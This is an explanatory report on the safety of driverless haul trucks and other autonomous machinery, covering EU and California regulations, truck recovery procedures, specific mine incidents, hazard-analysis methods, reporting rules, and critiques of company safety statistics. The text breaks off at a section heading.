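*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets safety requirements for the design of machinery, including driverless machines. It is due to replace an older directive from 20 January 2027. It defines a supervisor as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery, and describes the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information and can give limited orders.

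The law therefore does not require the supervisor to watch all the time. The machine's control system must perform the safety functions itself, even while carrying out a supervisor's order. The machine must also either work in an enclosed zone with protection around its edge or carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

Where a supervisory function is relevant, the European Union requires the following:

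- The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and safe state.
- The supervisor can do so only when able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices are working.
- The information from the machine gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning.
- The machine alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
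- The machine cannot operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The second requirement, read literally, covers stopping as well as starting, so a supervisor who lost the camera pictures would also be unable to stop the machine, just when stopping might be wise. It makes more sense to block only starting and moving. Manufacturers will need guidance on this point, or a design that stops the machine automatically when the supervisor loses the view.

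Ordinary remote driving goes beyond these limited orders. The regulation's definition of a driver includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. Separate rules apply to remote-controlled machinery, which must, for example, stop automatically if the driver loses control or if a confirming signal does not arrive within a set time. A control station used for both supervising and driving, like the one at Wilpinjong, may therefore have to meet both sets of rules.

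CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the European farm machinery industry, describes the supervisor as a "possibility". That is a fair reading of the regulation's phrase "where relevant", but a machine that has a supervisory function cannot run with it switched off. The duties apply whether engineers wrote the control software by hand or trained it, although the regulation has further rules for learned safety functions.

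The regulation does not set a maximum number of machines per supervisor. It mainly governs how manufacturers design machines, and lets member states make rules to protect the people who use them. It excludes farm tractors covered by the EU's separate tractor law, but not machinery mounted on them. A small driverless vineyard robot and a converted tractor doing the same work could therefore come under different rules.

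According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia's 2015 code applies to the autonomous machines in the pit but not to remote operations centres.

### California's rule on driverless tractors

California has a much stricter rule for farms. The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires self-propelled equipment moving under its own power to have an operator "stationed at the vehicular controls", so a supervisor in a distant control room does not meet the requirement. Western Livestock Journal's *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* dates the rule to 1977.

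A narrow exception applies when an operator stays within 10 feet of the controls and the machine moves at no more than 2 mph. Agri Marketing describes it as covering furrow-guided equipment, which follows the channels between crop rows. At 2 mph, a machine covers less than a metre per second, so a person walking beside it has a realistic chance of stopping it in time.

The rule had not changed by 31 August 2026, when The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the state had given no formal notice of new rules. The newspaper also found nothing about autonomous equipment on the responsible board's agendas from January to August.

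Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, allows driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*. This in effect limits them to empty fields. Six robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light at night near Hopland may qualify. But Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that a person in the field currently controls such equipment. A field with an employee in it may not count as empty, and Cal/OSHA has not confirmed Godwin's reading of the rule.

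The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board has rejected two petitions to change it. The second came from Monarch Tractor in December 2021. The board's *Proposed Petition Decision* cited Cal/OSHA's view that there was too little data to conclude that an autonomous tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. The board planned to learn more from a trial that Monarch was running under a temporary exemption, but in November 2025 the company filed layoff notices for 97 workers.

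An advisory committee then met three times. Agri-Pulse reports that staff afterwards set out four options:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines near people;
- require a safety driver or nearby observer during testing;
- require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, with prompt reporting of accidents and near misses;
- take no new action.

Jassy Grewal of the United Food and Commercial Workers union argued that without a person on the tractor, workers in front of or behind it would face a very significant risk. Farm groups reply that driverless machines keep people away from rollovers and pesticides, and that case-by-case approval would be too slow. Both concerns can be valid, because taking the driver off the tractor may make the driver safer without protecting someone picking crops beside it.

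Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian farms, but that existing law prevents anyone from collecting it. That is true of unsupervised work among employees, but the state could still learn something from machines working in empty fields, from trials with an observer close enough to stop the machine, and from the parks and roadsides where the California Farm Bureau says similar machines already run without a rider. This would help only if accident reports recorded whether a machine was driving itself, and the committee found that they generally do not.

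## What happens when people must approach or restart a stopped vehicle?

A supervisor can restart many stopped trucks from the control room, but some stops require someone to walk up to the truck, climb the ladder and drive it away manually, which mines call recovery. In November 2025, for example, a person took control of an autonomous truck in British Columbia after it slid while leaving a workshop (Government of British Columbia, 2025). Refuelling, inspection and repair also bring people close to the wheels.

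Approaching or restarting a stopped driverless truck is dangerous because the usual protection depends on keeping people and trucks apart. A buffer around a light vehicle is less useful to a mechanic who has got out and is standing beside a truck. In a manned fleet, the mechanic can also ask the driver to switch off the engine and stay put. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that removing operators from machines created new risks for the maintenance workers who still have to approach those machines.

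### What state is the truck in?

Whether a person can safely approach a stopped truck depends on its state. The table describes four states, though suppliers use different names for them.

| State | What the truck can do | What ends the state | Can a person approach on foot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Drive, or wait and then set off | A stop trigger or a person's command | No |
| Exception | Stand still, then resume on its own | The cause of the stop clearing, or a person overriding it | No |
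| Suspended | Stay shut down | A person deliberately releasing it | Yes, after checking that the right truck is suspended |
| Manual | Move only when someone drives it | A person changing the mode | Only if the driver agrees, or the truck is securely parked |

Exception mode is easy to misjudge. A truck that has stopped for a light vehicle is safe for that vehicle, but a person on the truck's ladder is in danger as soon as the light vehicle leaves, because the truck may start moving again.

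Trucks carry mode lights to show their state. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues report that when someone suspends a truck, its mode light changes, and so do the colour and symbol on the control screen. Mining staff called suspension a "virtual lockout".

### Getting to the truck safely

The same staff described how a worker should approach a truck in the field:

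1. The truck comes to a standstill.
2. The worker arrives in a vehicle with site-awareness equipment and locks the area before getting out. The vehicle stays there.
3. The worker shuts down the truck's engine by remote control.
4. Extra lights on the front of the truck confirm that the engine is off and the brakes are on.
5. The worker walks to the truck and boards it.

Someone else should keep watch, or the worker should carry a portable stop device. Nobody should board while the engine is running.

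Several of these steps can fail without anyone noticing. The locked area appears only on the screen in the vehicle, so a person on foot can wander out of it. Staff suggested marking its edge with a laser or giving workers a beeper. A portable stop device may not work where its radio signal is blocked. People also forget to lock the area. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a study reporting that trucks at Jimblebar drove into working areas because light-vehicle drivers had not locked the areas or had not pressed the button properly.

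One entry in the analysis by Hassall and colleagues allows a worker who has talked to the control room and checked the mode lights to approach a faulty truck without first pausing or suspending it. This exception is risky because it relies on people having correctly worked out why the truck stopped. Suspending every truck, whatever the apparent fault, would be safer. But a suspend command may not get through if the radio link is down, so the worker needs a stop device that doesn't depend on the same network.

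Suspending a truck through software also protects people less than the isolation mechanics use on other machines. A mechanic switches off the energy supply and fits a personal padlock so that nobody else can switch it back on. A colleague in a control room could release a suspended truck by mistake, for example by selecting the wrong one when two have stopped. Anyone working on a truck for more than a quick check should therefore isolate it physically as well.

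### Parking and restarting

Putting a truck in manual mode removes the risk that it will drive off by itself, but the truck can still roll. In February 2018, a truck that a worker had just parked rolled into a light vehicle. It is unclear from the published summary whether the ground sloped, whether the worker set the parking brake or whether the brake failed, so lost driving skill is only one possible explanation.

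Wheel chocks or a hollow in the ground can hold a parked truck even if its brake fails. Drivers can look for a suitable place to stop, but driverless trucks often stop wherever a fault or obstacle occurs. Hassall and colleagues report that staff do a separate risk assessment before recovering a truck from a slope, because they do not consider it stably parked.

The Department of Mines and Petroleum lists restarting a truck remotely without an adequate picture of its surroundings as a potential risk. The control room usually has to ask a person in the field whether the way is clear. According to the mining staff, one person's approval is enough, even if several people are in the area. Staff who have dealt with many false stops may also no longer check carefully.

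They added that after an override, a truck usually travels some distance before its obstacle detection works fully, so its sensors may not protect a person standing just in front of it. Control room staff should account for everyone in the area before they restart a truck. The same applies underground, where Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that staff had started automated machines in an isolated area while people were at another working face.

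### The near miss of December 2019

On 29 December 2019, two driverless trucks at an open pit in Western Australia moved off as two operators were about to board them. WorkSafe WA gives the following sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and some vehicles lost their connection.
2. Two driverless trucks stopped nearby. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their own connection and could not resume driving.
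3. The mine sent two operators to recover the trucks by hand. Staff also gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area.
4. The operators walked towards the trucks, which were in exception mode. Nobody had suspended them, and the operators did not notice the mode lights.
5. Someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost its connection. This removed the protective buffer that was holding the trucks.
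6. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward.
7. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Investigators later found that the two trucks had never lost their connection and had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs. The staff had therefore misunderstood both why the trucks had stopped and what deactivating the vehicles would do. If the trucks had been offline, removing the buffers might not have moved them.

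Haight and Burgess-Limerick say that all systems worked as designed. The communications trailer did break down, but its failure led to a safe stop, and the trucks later started moving without any further breakdown. The software held them while the buffer existed, released them when it disappeared and sounded the horns.

The regulator's other findings help explain the mistake of not noticing the lights. The mine's staff did not clearly understand what the trucks would do in each mode, and earlier communication problems may have made the operators less wary. Staff could also override functions that the designers had intended as critical safety controls. The trucks' sensors did not detect the people about to board.

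The regulator called for clearly defined states in which people can safely approach a truck, for those states to be recognisable in the field, and for a risk assessment wherever staff can override a safety control. It also asked mines to consider moving stopped trucks by remote driving or a "follow me" function, so that nobody has to board them. Remote driving would have been little use if the trucks had actually lost their connection, which is one reason the regulator also asked for more robust networks.

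### The collision of October 2018

On 3 October 2018, a worker arrived to recover a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp, leaving other trucks a single lane to pass. The worker started the truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a second truck, and the two collided.

When the first truck entered the passing lane, its site-awareness system was not fully operational. Haight and Burgess-Limerick explain that the system needed time after the restart before it began broadcasting the truck's position. The second truck therefore had no warning that the first had moved. The worker could not see the second truck approaching from behind, and nothing in the cab showed that the broadcast had not started.

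Haight and Burgess-Limerick again conclude that every component functioned as intended. The delay was part of the normal start-up, but a driver could move the truck before the delay ended. A designer could keep the brakes on until the control system receives a valid position, or at least show the driver when the broadcast starts. A mine with older trucks could close the passing lane until the control room sees the recovered truck on its map.

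### Looking for unsafe commands

Engineers often study risk by listing a machine's components and asking how each could fail. One widely used version of this method is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). Applied to a communications trailer, it would show that trucks stop when the trailer fails, which looks like lost production rather than a danger to people.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the commands that people and software give. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, explains the method using an autonomous work machine as an example. In outline, the analysts:

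1. name the outcome to prevent, such as a truck moving while someone is boarding it;
2. draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back;
3. ask of each command whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or apply it for the wrong length of time;
4. look for the reasons it might happen, including missing or misleading information.

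The next table applies these questions to December 2019. The last column contains possible remedies, not the regulator's findings.

| Command | How it was unsafe | What people or software did not know | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the trucks | Nobody gave it | The operators did not know that the trucks could still resume | Require a confirmed suspension before anyone leaves their vehicle |
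| Deactivate the last light vehicle | Someone gave it while people were near the trucks | Staff did not know that this vehicle's buffer was holding the trucks | Show which trucks a deactivation will release, and block it until they are suspended |
| Resume driving | The software gave it while people were boarding | The software had no information that people were there | Require a person to approve a restart after a communications fault |

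A list of broken parts would be most likely to miss the case in the second row. Deactivating a light vehicle also acted as a start command for two trucks, though it appeared to affect only the light vehicle. A diagram that traces what each command affects can reveal this kind of link before anyone gets hurt.

If the third remedy required a person's approval for every truck after a communications fault, one network failure could leave a supervisor with a long queue of stopped trucks. The mine could limit the rule to areas where a recovery is under way.

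### How well does the method work?

There is little evidence that STPA finds more hazards than other methods when mining staff use it. *Predicting Human-System Interaction Risks Associated with Autonomous Systems in Mining* (Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, 2022) tested four methods in three one-day workshops. Nine people from the industry attended the workshop on driverless haulage on 25 May 2021, the day after the regulator approved its report on the near miss.

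Besides STPA and FMECA, they tried a general hazard review and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER), which examines the shortcuts and habits people use when making decisions. Across the three workshops, no method was significantly more effective than the others. Participants rated SAfER highest overall, but Hassall had developed it, and each workshop had only eight or nine participants from industry.

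Analysts using the older methods also found hazards in which nothing breaks. In the general review, they listed a truck moving off as a person approaches. In the FMECA session, they treated people's tasks as components and listed suspending the wrong truck and switching off an escort vehicle's buffer too soon. How analysts define a "component" may therefore matter as much as the method they choose.

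None of the haulage tables from the workshop, including the STPA one, described a deactivated vehicle releasing a truck that was waiting for it. The agenda allowed 75 minutes per method, and the STPA group analysed only a few commands, which is too little to judge what a full analysis would find. One participant said that STPA cannot be done without knowledge of the control systems, so a mine would need its supplier's help to draw an accurate diagram.

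STPA also gives no probabilities. If crews recovered ten trucks a day and forgot to suspend one in every 500, they would approach an unsuspended truck about seven times a year. STPA can show that forgetting the command is dangerous, but not how often crews forget it or how likely the truck is to move when they do. A mine could estimate how often crews forget by checking its control-system records to see whether staff had suspended each truck before switching it to manual mode.

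Hassall and colleagues propose a combined method that uses STPA to identify unsafe commands and then rates their likelihood and consequences, as FMECA does. This would help a mine decide what to fix first. But without data from the mine, the ratings would be judgements, and a rare sequence like the one in December 2019 could easily get a low score.

Large fleets are also difficult to analyse. Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, argue that STPA suits fixed, single systems and cannot deal well with behaviour that emerges when many machines interact. Baumgart works for Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs such fleets. The December 2019 table was easy to fill in because the investigation had already identified the vehicles that mattered. Before an accident, analysts would have to consider many combinations of trucks, buffers and people. A mine could test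 some of them by replaying its traffic records in a simulator, removing one light vehicle at a time and checking which trucks start to move.

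## What do the incident records show?

Most of the accidents described so far became public because mining law required companies to report them. The record therefore depends on which events companies must report, and this varies by state and industry.

### What a mine must report

The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code for Western Australia listed incidents specific to autonomous machines and said which ones mines had to report under the state's 1994 mine safety law. New work health and safety laws replaced those rules on 31 March 2022, according to the department's *Reporting a notifiable incident*. The table compares the 2015 list with the current duties in WorkSafe Western Australia's *Incident notification* (2023). The current list is more general, so some entries in the last column are interpretations.

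| Event | 2015 list | Current duty |
|---|---|---|
| A machine leaves its designated area because of a malfunction | Report | Report as a loss of control |
| A machine moves before the "all clear" | Report | Report as an unintended movement |
| A machine fails to stop on command | Report | Report |
| A machine fails to change speed or direction on command | Report | Probably report as a loss of control |
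| A machine fails to start | No report | Not on the list |
| A collision | Report | Report if control was lost or serious harm was possible |
| A near miss | Report if potentially serious | Report if serious harm was possible |

The duty to report a truck's failure to stop applies whether the stop command came from the control room or the truck's own control system. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Reportable incident in mining*, updated in September 2025, still includes this duty.

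The reporting duty leaves out failures to start. A stationary truck endangers nobody by itself, but someone may have to walk up to it and recover it by hand. Two operators were nearly run over this way in December 2019. Mines report recoveries that go wrong but don't have to count those that go well, so nobody can use these reports to work out how risky a recovery is.

The new wording is also broader. According to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *What accidents and incidents need to be reported for a mining operation?*, the old law covered loss of control of heavy earth-moving equipment. The current duty covers loss of control of any vehicle or other machinery, so a rise in reports after March 2022 could come from the change in the law.

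Mines must report deaths, serious injuries and certain dangerous incidents immediately and leave the site undisturbed for an inspector. If nobody is seriously hurt in one of the events in the table, the mine usually only has to notify the regulator as soon as practicable. If a truck slides on a wet ramp, the road may dry or a grader may smooth it before anyone from outside the mine sees it.

The 2015 list still refers to sections of the old law. Martin Ralph, the state's chief inspector of mines, told Australia's Mining Monthly that the regulator was reviewing the code to match the new law and changes in technology.

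New South Wales has also replaced its rules. In a 2020 guideline, the NSW Resources Regulator told mines to report three kinds of event under a 2014 regulation: loss of control of remote or autonomous heavy earthmoving machinery, unintended movement or failure to stop, and collisions. The current law, the NSW Government's *Work Health and Safety (Mines and Petroleum Sites) Regulation 2022* (2022), keeps the duty to report loss of control, including braking or steering failures, in almost the same words. It also requires mines to report an uncontrolled fire on a mobile machine in operation, whether or not anyone is driving it.

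A mine must report such an event within seven days, or within 48 hours of learning that it caused an injury or illness. Coal mines must also notify an industry safety and health representative, so someone outside the company and the regulator learns of it too.

The regulation separately lists dangerous incidents that a mine must report even if nobody was nearby, provided that a person could usually have been there. A mine might argue that incidents in a zone that normally excludes people do not meet this condition. The duty to report a loss of control has no such condition, so it applies to a driverless truck that slides in an empty pit.

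### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

The most complete public review is by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who searched the Western Australian regulator's published summaries from January 2010 to May 2021. They found 61 incidents with automated mining equipment, 53 involving haul trucks and eight involving drills. The next table groups the truck incidents. The last row is calculated by subtraction, which assumes the categories do not overlap.

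| Truck incidents | Number | Share of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A manned vehicle entered the truck's permission line | 18 | 34% |
| The truck lost traction | 10 | 19% |
| A mechanical or electrical component failed | 10 | 19% |
| Other | 15 | 28% |

Seven of the 18 encounters with manned vehicles (39%) ended in a collision. The true chance that a driver who enters a permission line will be hit is probably much lower, because a mine is much more likely to report a collision than an encounter in which the truck stopped in good time.

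The category also gives little information about why the manned vehicle was there. Some drivers misread a display, and one seems to have expected the truck to give way. Another was looking at a site-awareness screen between the front seats and stopped about four metres from the truck. A mine could move that screen into the driver's line of sight.

Component failures account for only about a fifth of the truck incidents. Some caused trucks to hit windrows or brake so hard that they slid. Better maintenance could prevent some of these failures, but it would do little to prevent incidents caused by wet roads or by drivers who enter a truck's path.

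Some of the other 15 incidents had little to do with automation, including smoke from a tyre and the lightning strike of January 2018. The reviewers suggest the strike would be better described as a "serious incident avoided by automation", because a driver could have been in the cab.

Two of the eight drill incidents involved smoke or fire. The other six happened while the drill was moving between work areas: two drills hit a windrow or trough, three collided or nearly collided with another drill, and one hit a light vehicle. Drills move slowly, so these collisions are less likely to be severe. But they show that obstacle detection can fail even at low speed, and the summaries typically omit the cause of the failure.

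The mix of incidents looks different in a mine's own records. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, loss of traction on wet roads accounted for 27% of driverless truck incidents. The machines that clean up around the excavators had the most incidents. The control system could switch a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, which surprised dozer operators who were not watching their displays. Paying attention to intersections, the main lesson of the state summaries, would not have protected these operators.

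Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined 91,957 injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020. A word search found 76 that seemed to involve automation and six that mentioned robots, but none involved automated mining equipment. In most of the 76, someone accidentally switched a machine between manual and automatic or did not know which mode it was in. The machines included pallet stackers, doors and conveyors.

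This result is weak evidence that driverless vehicles were safe in the United States. US mines may have had too few of them to produce many accidents, and a word search misses any report whose writer did not mention that the machine was driving itself.

### British Columbia's weekly bulletins

British Columbia's regulator publishes short notices of mine incidents in weekly bulletins, such as the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026). Most notices about driverless trucks carry an "autonomous" label. Seven bulletins from the 27 weeks between 22 December 2025 and 28 June 2026 contain at least eight incidents involving these trucks, and the total for the period may be higher.

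| Week of report | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December 2025 | A lubrication attendant boarded a driverless truck without the required protection | Autonomous |
| 29 December 2025 to 4 January 2026 | An empty truck slid on a ramp | Autonomous |
| 9–15 February 2026 | The engine of a loaded truck caught fire | Fire |
| 16–22 February 2026 | A contractor under escort drove in an autonomous zone without the appropriate controls | Autonomous |
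| 23 February to 1 March 2026 | One loaded truck slid into the oncoming lane, and another spun 90 degrees in its own lane | Autonomous (both) |
| 1–7 June 2026 | Two unauthorised vehicles entered an autonomous zone without the required protection | Autonomous |
| 22–28 June 2026 | A light vehicle entered a loaded truck's path at an intersection, and the truck stopped about three metres away | Autonomous |

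Anyone who counted only the "autonomous" entries would miss the engine fire. The wording of the label also varies slightly, so a search for one exact phrase would miss the entry about the contractor. A regulator could solve this by recording the type of event and how the machine was operating in separate fields.

Encounters with manned vehicles and loss of traction also appear in British Columbia, five years after the Western Australian review ended. Three of the eight incidents were slides, as was the one outside a workshop in November 2025. All four slides were reported between November and early March, so snow or ice may have contributed, but the notices about the two loaded trucks do not mention the road surface.

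Trucks with drivers also slid that winter. In the last full week of December, a loaded truck slid into another, and first-aid staff assessed one of the operators for back injuries. The bulletins do not include the number of trucks of each kind that were working, so we cannot compare how often each kind slid.

In three of the eight cases, nothing moved unexpectedly and nobody braked: the attendant who boarded a truck, the contractor under escort, and the two unauthorised vehicles. These reports are especially useful because they show access rules failing before anyone gets hurt. But a mine that reports many of them may be better at noticing them, so a high number does not prove that the site is dangerous.

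### The dispute at Escondida

In an August 2025 dispute at Escondida, the union said two accidents had happened a week apart, while BHP said one of them had happened in March. A dated public notice would have helped resolve the disagreement over dates.

The date matters because the union attributed the accidents to the newly completed automation programme, and two accidents a week apart would support that argument better than two five months apart. According to Cambero and colleagues, the union said that the reality was "revealing a huge risk" less than a month after BHP's announcement.

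BHP also said that nobody was exposed when the truck hit the shovel, and that its internal investigation was continuing. Shovels normally have an operator in the cab, so either this cab was empty or BHP did not consider the operator to be at risk. BHP did not say which in its published statement. The difference is important because shovel operators work beside the trucks all shift.

### Known injuries and possible deaths

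The water-cart driver in the 2014 collision in Western Australia suffered minor injuries. None of the accidents with driverless vehicles described so far is known to have killed anyone, but such vehicles may have caused deaths in other accidents. The detailed records come from Australia, but about 68% of the world's autonomous and autonomous-ready haul trucks were in China in July 2026, by GlobalData's count.

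Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from semi-autonomous underground loaders. They attribute this at least partly to keeping people and other machines out of the loaders' areas. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if people shared those areas.

The NSW Resources Regulator says that operators of remote-controlled mining machines have been crushed after standing too close to them. A person was controlling each machine, so these were not driverless in the sense used here. But an empty cab does not protect someone standing beside the machine, whether a person or a computer is steering it.

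The reporting rules alone make it hard to support a claim of zero harm at warehouses, ports and farms. All Western Australian workplaces must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous incidents on a set list. That list does not include a vehicle moving unexpectedly or failing to stop, although mines must report both.

Suppose a driverless pallet truck knocks a worker over, and the worker sees a doctor and misses five days of work. At a mine, the company would have to report the injury because it needed medical treatment. At a warehouse, the company would probably not have to report it, unless the worker was admitted to hospital, had one of the listed serious injuries or was likely to be unable to do normal work for at least ten days. If the truck missed the worker by a few centimetres, the warehouse would not normally have to report the near miss.

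A national review considered the wider problem of incidents with large mobile machines, according to *Incident notification provisions in the model Work Health and Safety (WHS) Act* (2023), a submission from CME, Western Australia's mining industry body. Even a wider duty to report incidents would help little if the reports did not show whether the machine was driving itself, which is already a problem with reports of farm accidents in California.

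### What is missing from the records

The Western Australian summaries give the number of incidents but not the hours the trucks ran. Fleets grew a great deal between 2010 and 2021, so the number of incidents could have risen even as each truck became safer.

The New South Wales regulator may not know how many autonomous machines are running. *NSW Mine Safety Legislation* (Burns, 2022) explains that mines do not have to notify the regulator when they introduce autonomous equipment. Burns, then the state's chief inspector, knew of one surface mine with a modest fleet of driverless trucks and two underground mines with autonomous loaders. A regulator can keep track of three sites informally, but this will become difficult as more mines automate.

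**Minor events.** *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) analysed 998 safety incidents with manned and driverless trucks at one Western Australian mine. The state's public summaries, which cover more than 11 years, contain only 61 incidents with automated equipment. The figures are not directly comparable, because many of the 998 incidents involved manned trucks, but they suggest that a mine can record many incidents that do not become public.

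Some events are known only because driverless trucks record their own movements. In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through an intersection less than ten metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it, and its driver did not report it. The mine discovered the near miss by replaying the truck's data. If the truck had also had a driver and neither driver had reported the near miss, there might have been no record of it.

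**Causes.** Many summaries mention that an investigation has begun but don't give its result. The summary of the 2019 collision at Christmas Creek is a single sentence stating that one truck reversed into another.

Early summaries can also leave out the main cause. The December 2019 summary states that two trucks lost communication and later moved off, but not that staff had deactivated the light vehicles whose buffers were holding the trucks in place. Anyone classifying the incident from the summary alone would probably have attributed it to a communication failure. The summary of the 2014 water-cart collision, as Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce it, does not mention the driver's injuries, which appear only in the regulator's longer report.

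When a reportable incident at a Western Australian mine causes an injury or illness, the mine must describe what each affected person was doing and which machinery was involved. It must also classify the incident using a coding system published in 2008, the year the first commercial driverless haulage systems arrived at surface mines. WorkSafe Western Australia's list of required details does not include the software version or whether the machine was in autonomous, exception or manual mode.

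Without the software version, a regulator cannot tell whether three similar accidents at different mines happened before or after the same update. The supplier might know, but it has a commercial interest in how others interpret the accidents. Adding the version and the mode to the form would take mines little effort, since the control system already holds both.

The British Columbia notices quoted above do not name the mine or the supplier, so readers cannot tell whether two slides in one week happened on the same ramp. Much of the more detailed evidence comes from companies that chose to share their records. The doctoral thesis *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020) was, according to its abstract, the first study of driverless truck incidents at a mine. It appeared 12 years after the first commercial systems and combined incident records with mineworkers'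 experiences.

Companies have some good reasons to keep these records private. Workers may report fewer mistakes if they expect them to appear in the news, and a mine that publishes every minor event can look worse than one that publishes nothing. A regulator could collect the full records, remove the names of people and sites, and publish the rest with the hours worked and the software version, so that researchers could compare suppliers and updates.

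## Are driverless fleets safer than the manned fleets they replace?

A fair comparison of driverless and manned fleets requires the number of incidents per hour worked. The public incident summaries leave out the hours, so the published comparisons, which all favour driverless trucks, rely on mining companies' own figures. Driverless trucks probably do collide with each other less often than manned ones, and they have no driver in the cab to be injured. But the companies' figures are weak evidence of how large the improvement is, or of whether it extends to the people who still work in the pit.

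### Three company comparisons

Haight and Burgess-Limerick bring together the following comparisons. The last column is calculated where the companies did not state it.

| What the company compared | Manned, or before conversion | Driverless, or after conversion | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All haul truck incidents at BHP's Jimblebar mine, 2014 and 2018 financial years | 590 per million hours | 51 per million hours | 91% |
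| Collision incidents at BHP's non-autonomous mines and at Jimblebar | No rate quoted | No rate quoted | 75% |
| Collision near misses involving trucks at Rio Tinto's surface sites | 2.76 per million truck hours | 0.27 per million truck hours | 90% |

Brandon Craig, the head of BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, gave investors the 75% figure in 2022. According to AMSJ, he was also presenting a plan to convert up to 1,000 pieces of equipment, including 220 haul trucks, so he had a reason to choose a favourable comparison. He does not define "collision incident" in the quoted part of his speech.

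Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe "demonstrable reductions in collision risks" and cite both companies' records. That wording is too strong unless the figures are consistent and nothing else explains the difference.

### Does the fall at Jimblebar measure automation?

As the Jimblebar mine converted its trucks, its incident rate rose from 589 per million hours in the 2014 financial year to 858 in 2015, then fell to 724, 540 and finally 51, according to the study behind the first comparison. The last drop was about 90% in one year. The mine may have retired many of its manned trucks that year, but staff may also have changed how they recorded incidents or hours.

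In the study's direct comparison, manned trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours over the whole period and driverless trucks averaged 866. On these figures, driverless trucks had about 11% fewer incidents per hour, rather than 91% fewer.

The averages also contradict the yearly rates. They imply that the two fleets together had between 866 and 968 incidents per million hours, but the mine's highest rate in any year was 858. An average cannot be higher than every number that goes into it, so some of these figures must use different hours or contain an error. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither the 91% nor the 11% is a reliable estimate of automation's effect.

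### Different ways of counting

Staff at Jimblebar filed many driverless truck incidents as "financial" rather than "safety". The researcher discovered this only because some incidents he had heard about were missing from his first search. The label makes some sense, because a collision between two trucks with nobody aboard costs money but injures no one. However, leaving such collisions out of a safety total makes a driverless fleet look better even if the trucks drive no more safely. It is unclear whether BHP's 75% figure includes them.

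Automatic recording has the opposite effect. Komatsu's promotional article *AHS and Safety* points out that driverless trucks log events that drivers might not report. At Jimblebar, 190 of the 432 driverless truck incidents were lane breaches, some of which a driver might not have reported.

This matters for Rio Tinto's figures too. At the 2023 forum in New South Wales where the company presented them, Margetts (2023) warned that near misses are "significantly under-reported" across all sectors. If drivers at Rio Tinto's manned sites reported only half of their near misses, the true rate there was about 5.5 per million hours, and the advantage of the driverless sites was larger than it appears.

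But this reasoning works only if both kinds of site defined a near miss the same way, and definitions can vary enormously. The Jimblebar study lists 135 incidents in which a driverless truck detected a possible collision with another machine. Its average rate implies that these trucks ran for about half a million hours, which gives around 270 detections per million hours. That is a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate of 0.27, probably because Rio Tinto counted only much closer encounters.

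With such a narrow definition, a few judgements can change the result. At 0.27 per million hours, trucks would have fewer than three near misses in ten million hours. If staff judged one more encounter close enough to count, the rate would rise by more than a third.

### Different mines and other safety measures

Differences between mines can also distort safety comparisons. About half of Rio Tinto's surface sites use driverless trucks, and most of those are in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that these sites may differ from the others in more than automation. For example, the roads, weather and local safety rules may be different. BHP's 75% figure has the same weakness because it compares one mine with several others.

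Mines also introduce other safety measures while they automate. In the same speech, Craig mentioned a separate anti-collision programme for vehicles. He reported a 65% fall in potentially fatal events across the iron ore business between 2018 and 2022, and credited automation with only part of it. Jimblebar once stopped work for several hours after a series of minor incidents so that managers could review the safety rules with every team. According to Mining Magazine's *Jimblebar temporary halt was due to safety briefing*, nothing indicated that the driverless trucks were involved. Such a briefing might reduce incidents for a while at any mine.

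Some of the improvement may also come from changes that a manned mine could make. To run driverless trucks, a mine has to control access, fit manned vehicles with site-awareness equipment and retrain its workforce. At Jimblebar, manned trucks failed to give way to other vehicles 74 times. With permission lines, such breaches between driverless haul trucks fell to zero. Drivers of manned trucks might also have avoided some of the 74 breaches if they had been able to see similar lines on a screen. Comparing an automated mine with an older manned one does not separate the effect of removing the driver from that of better traffic control.

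A mine that converts in steps could produce better evidence. S&P Global reports that the plan at South Flank, another BHP iron ore mine, was to convert 41 trucks in phases across five zones. If staff used the same definitions throughout, they could compare converted zones with unconverted ones in the same months and under the same management. This would remove many differences in weather and safety campaigns, although roads and traffic might still differ between zones.

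### A simulation with most of the answer built in

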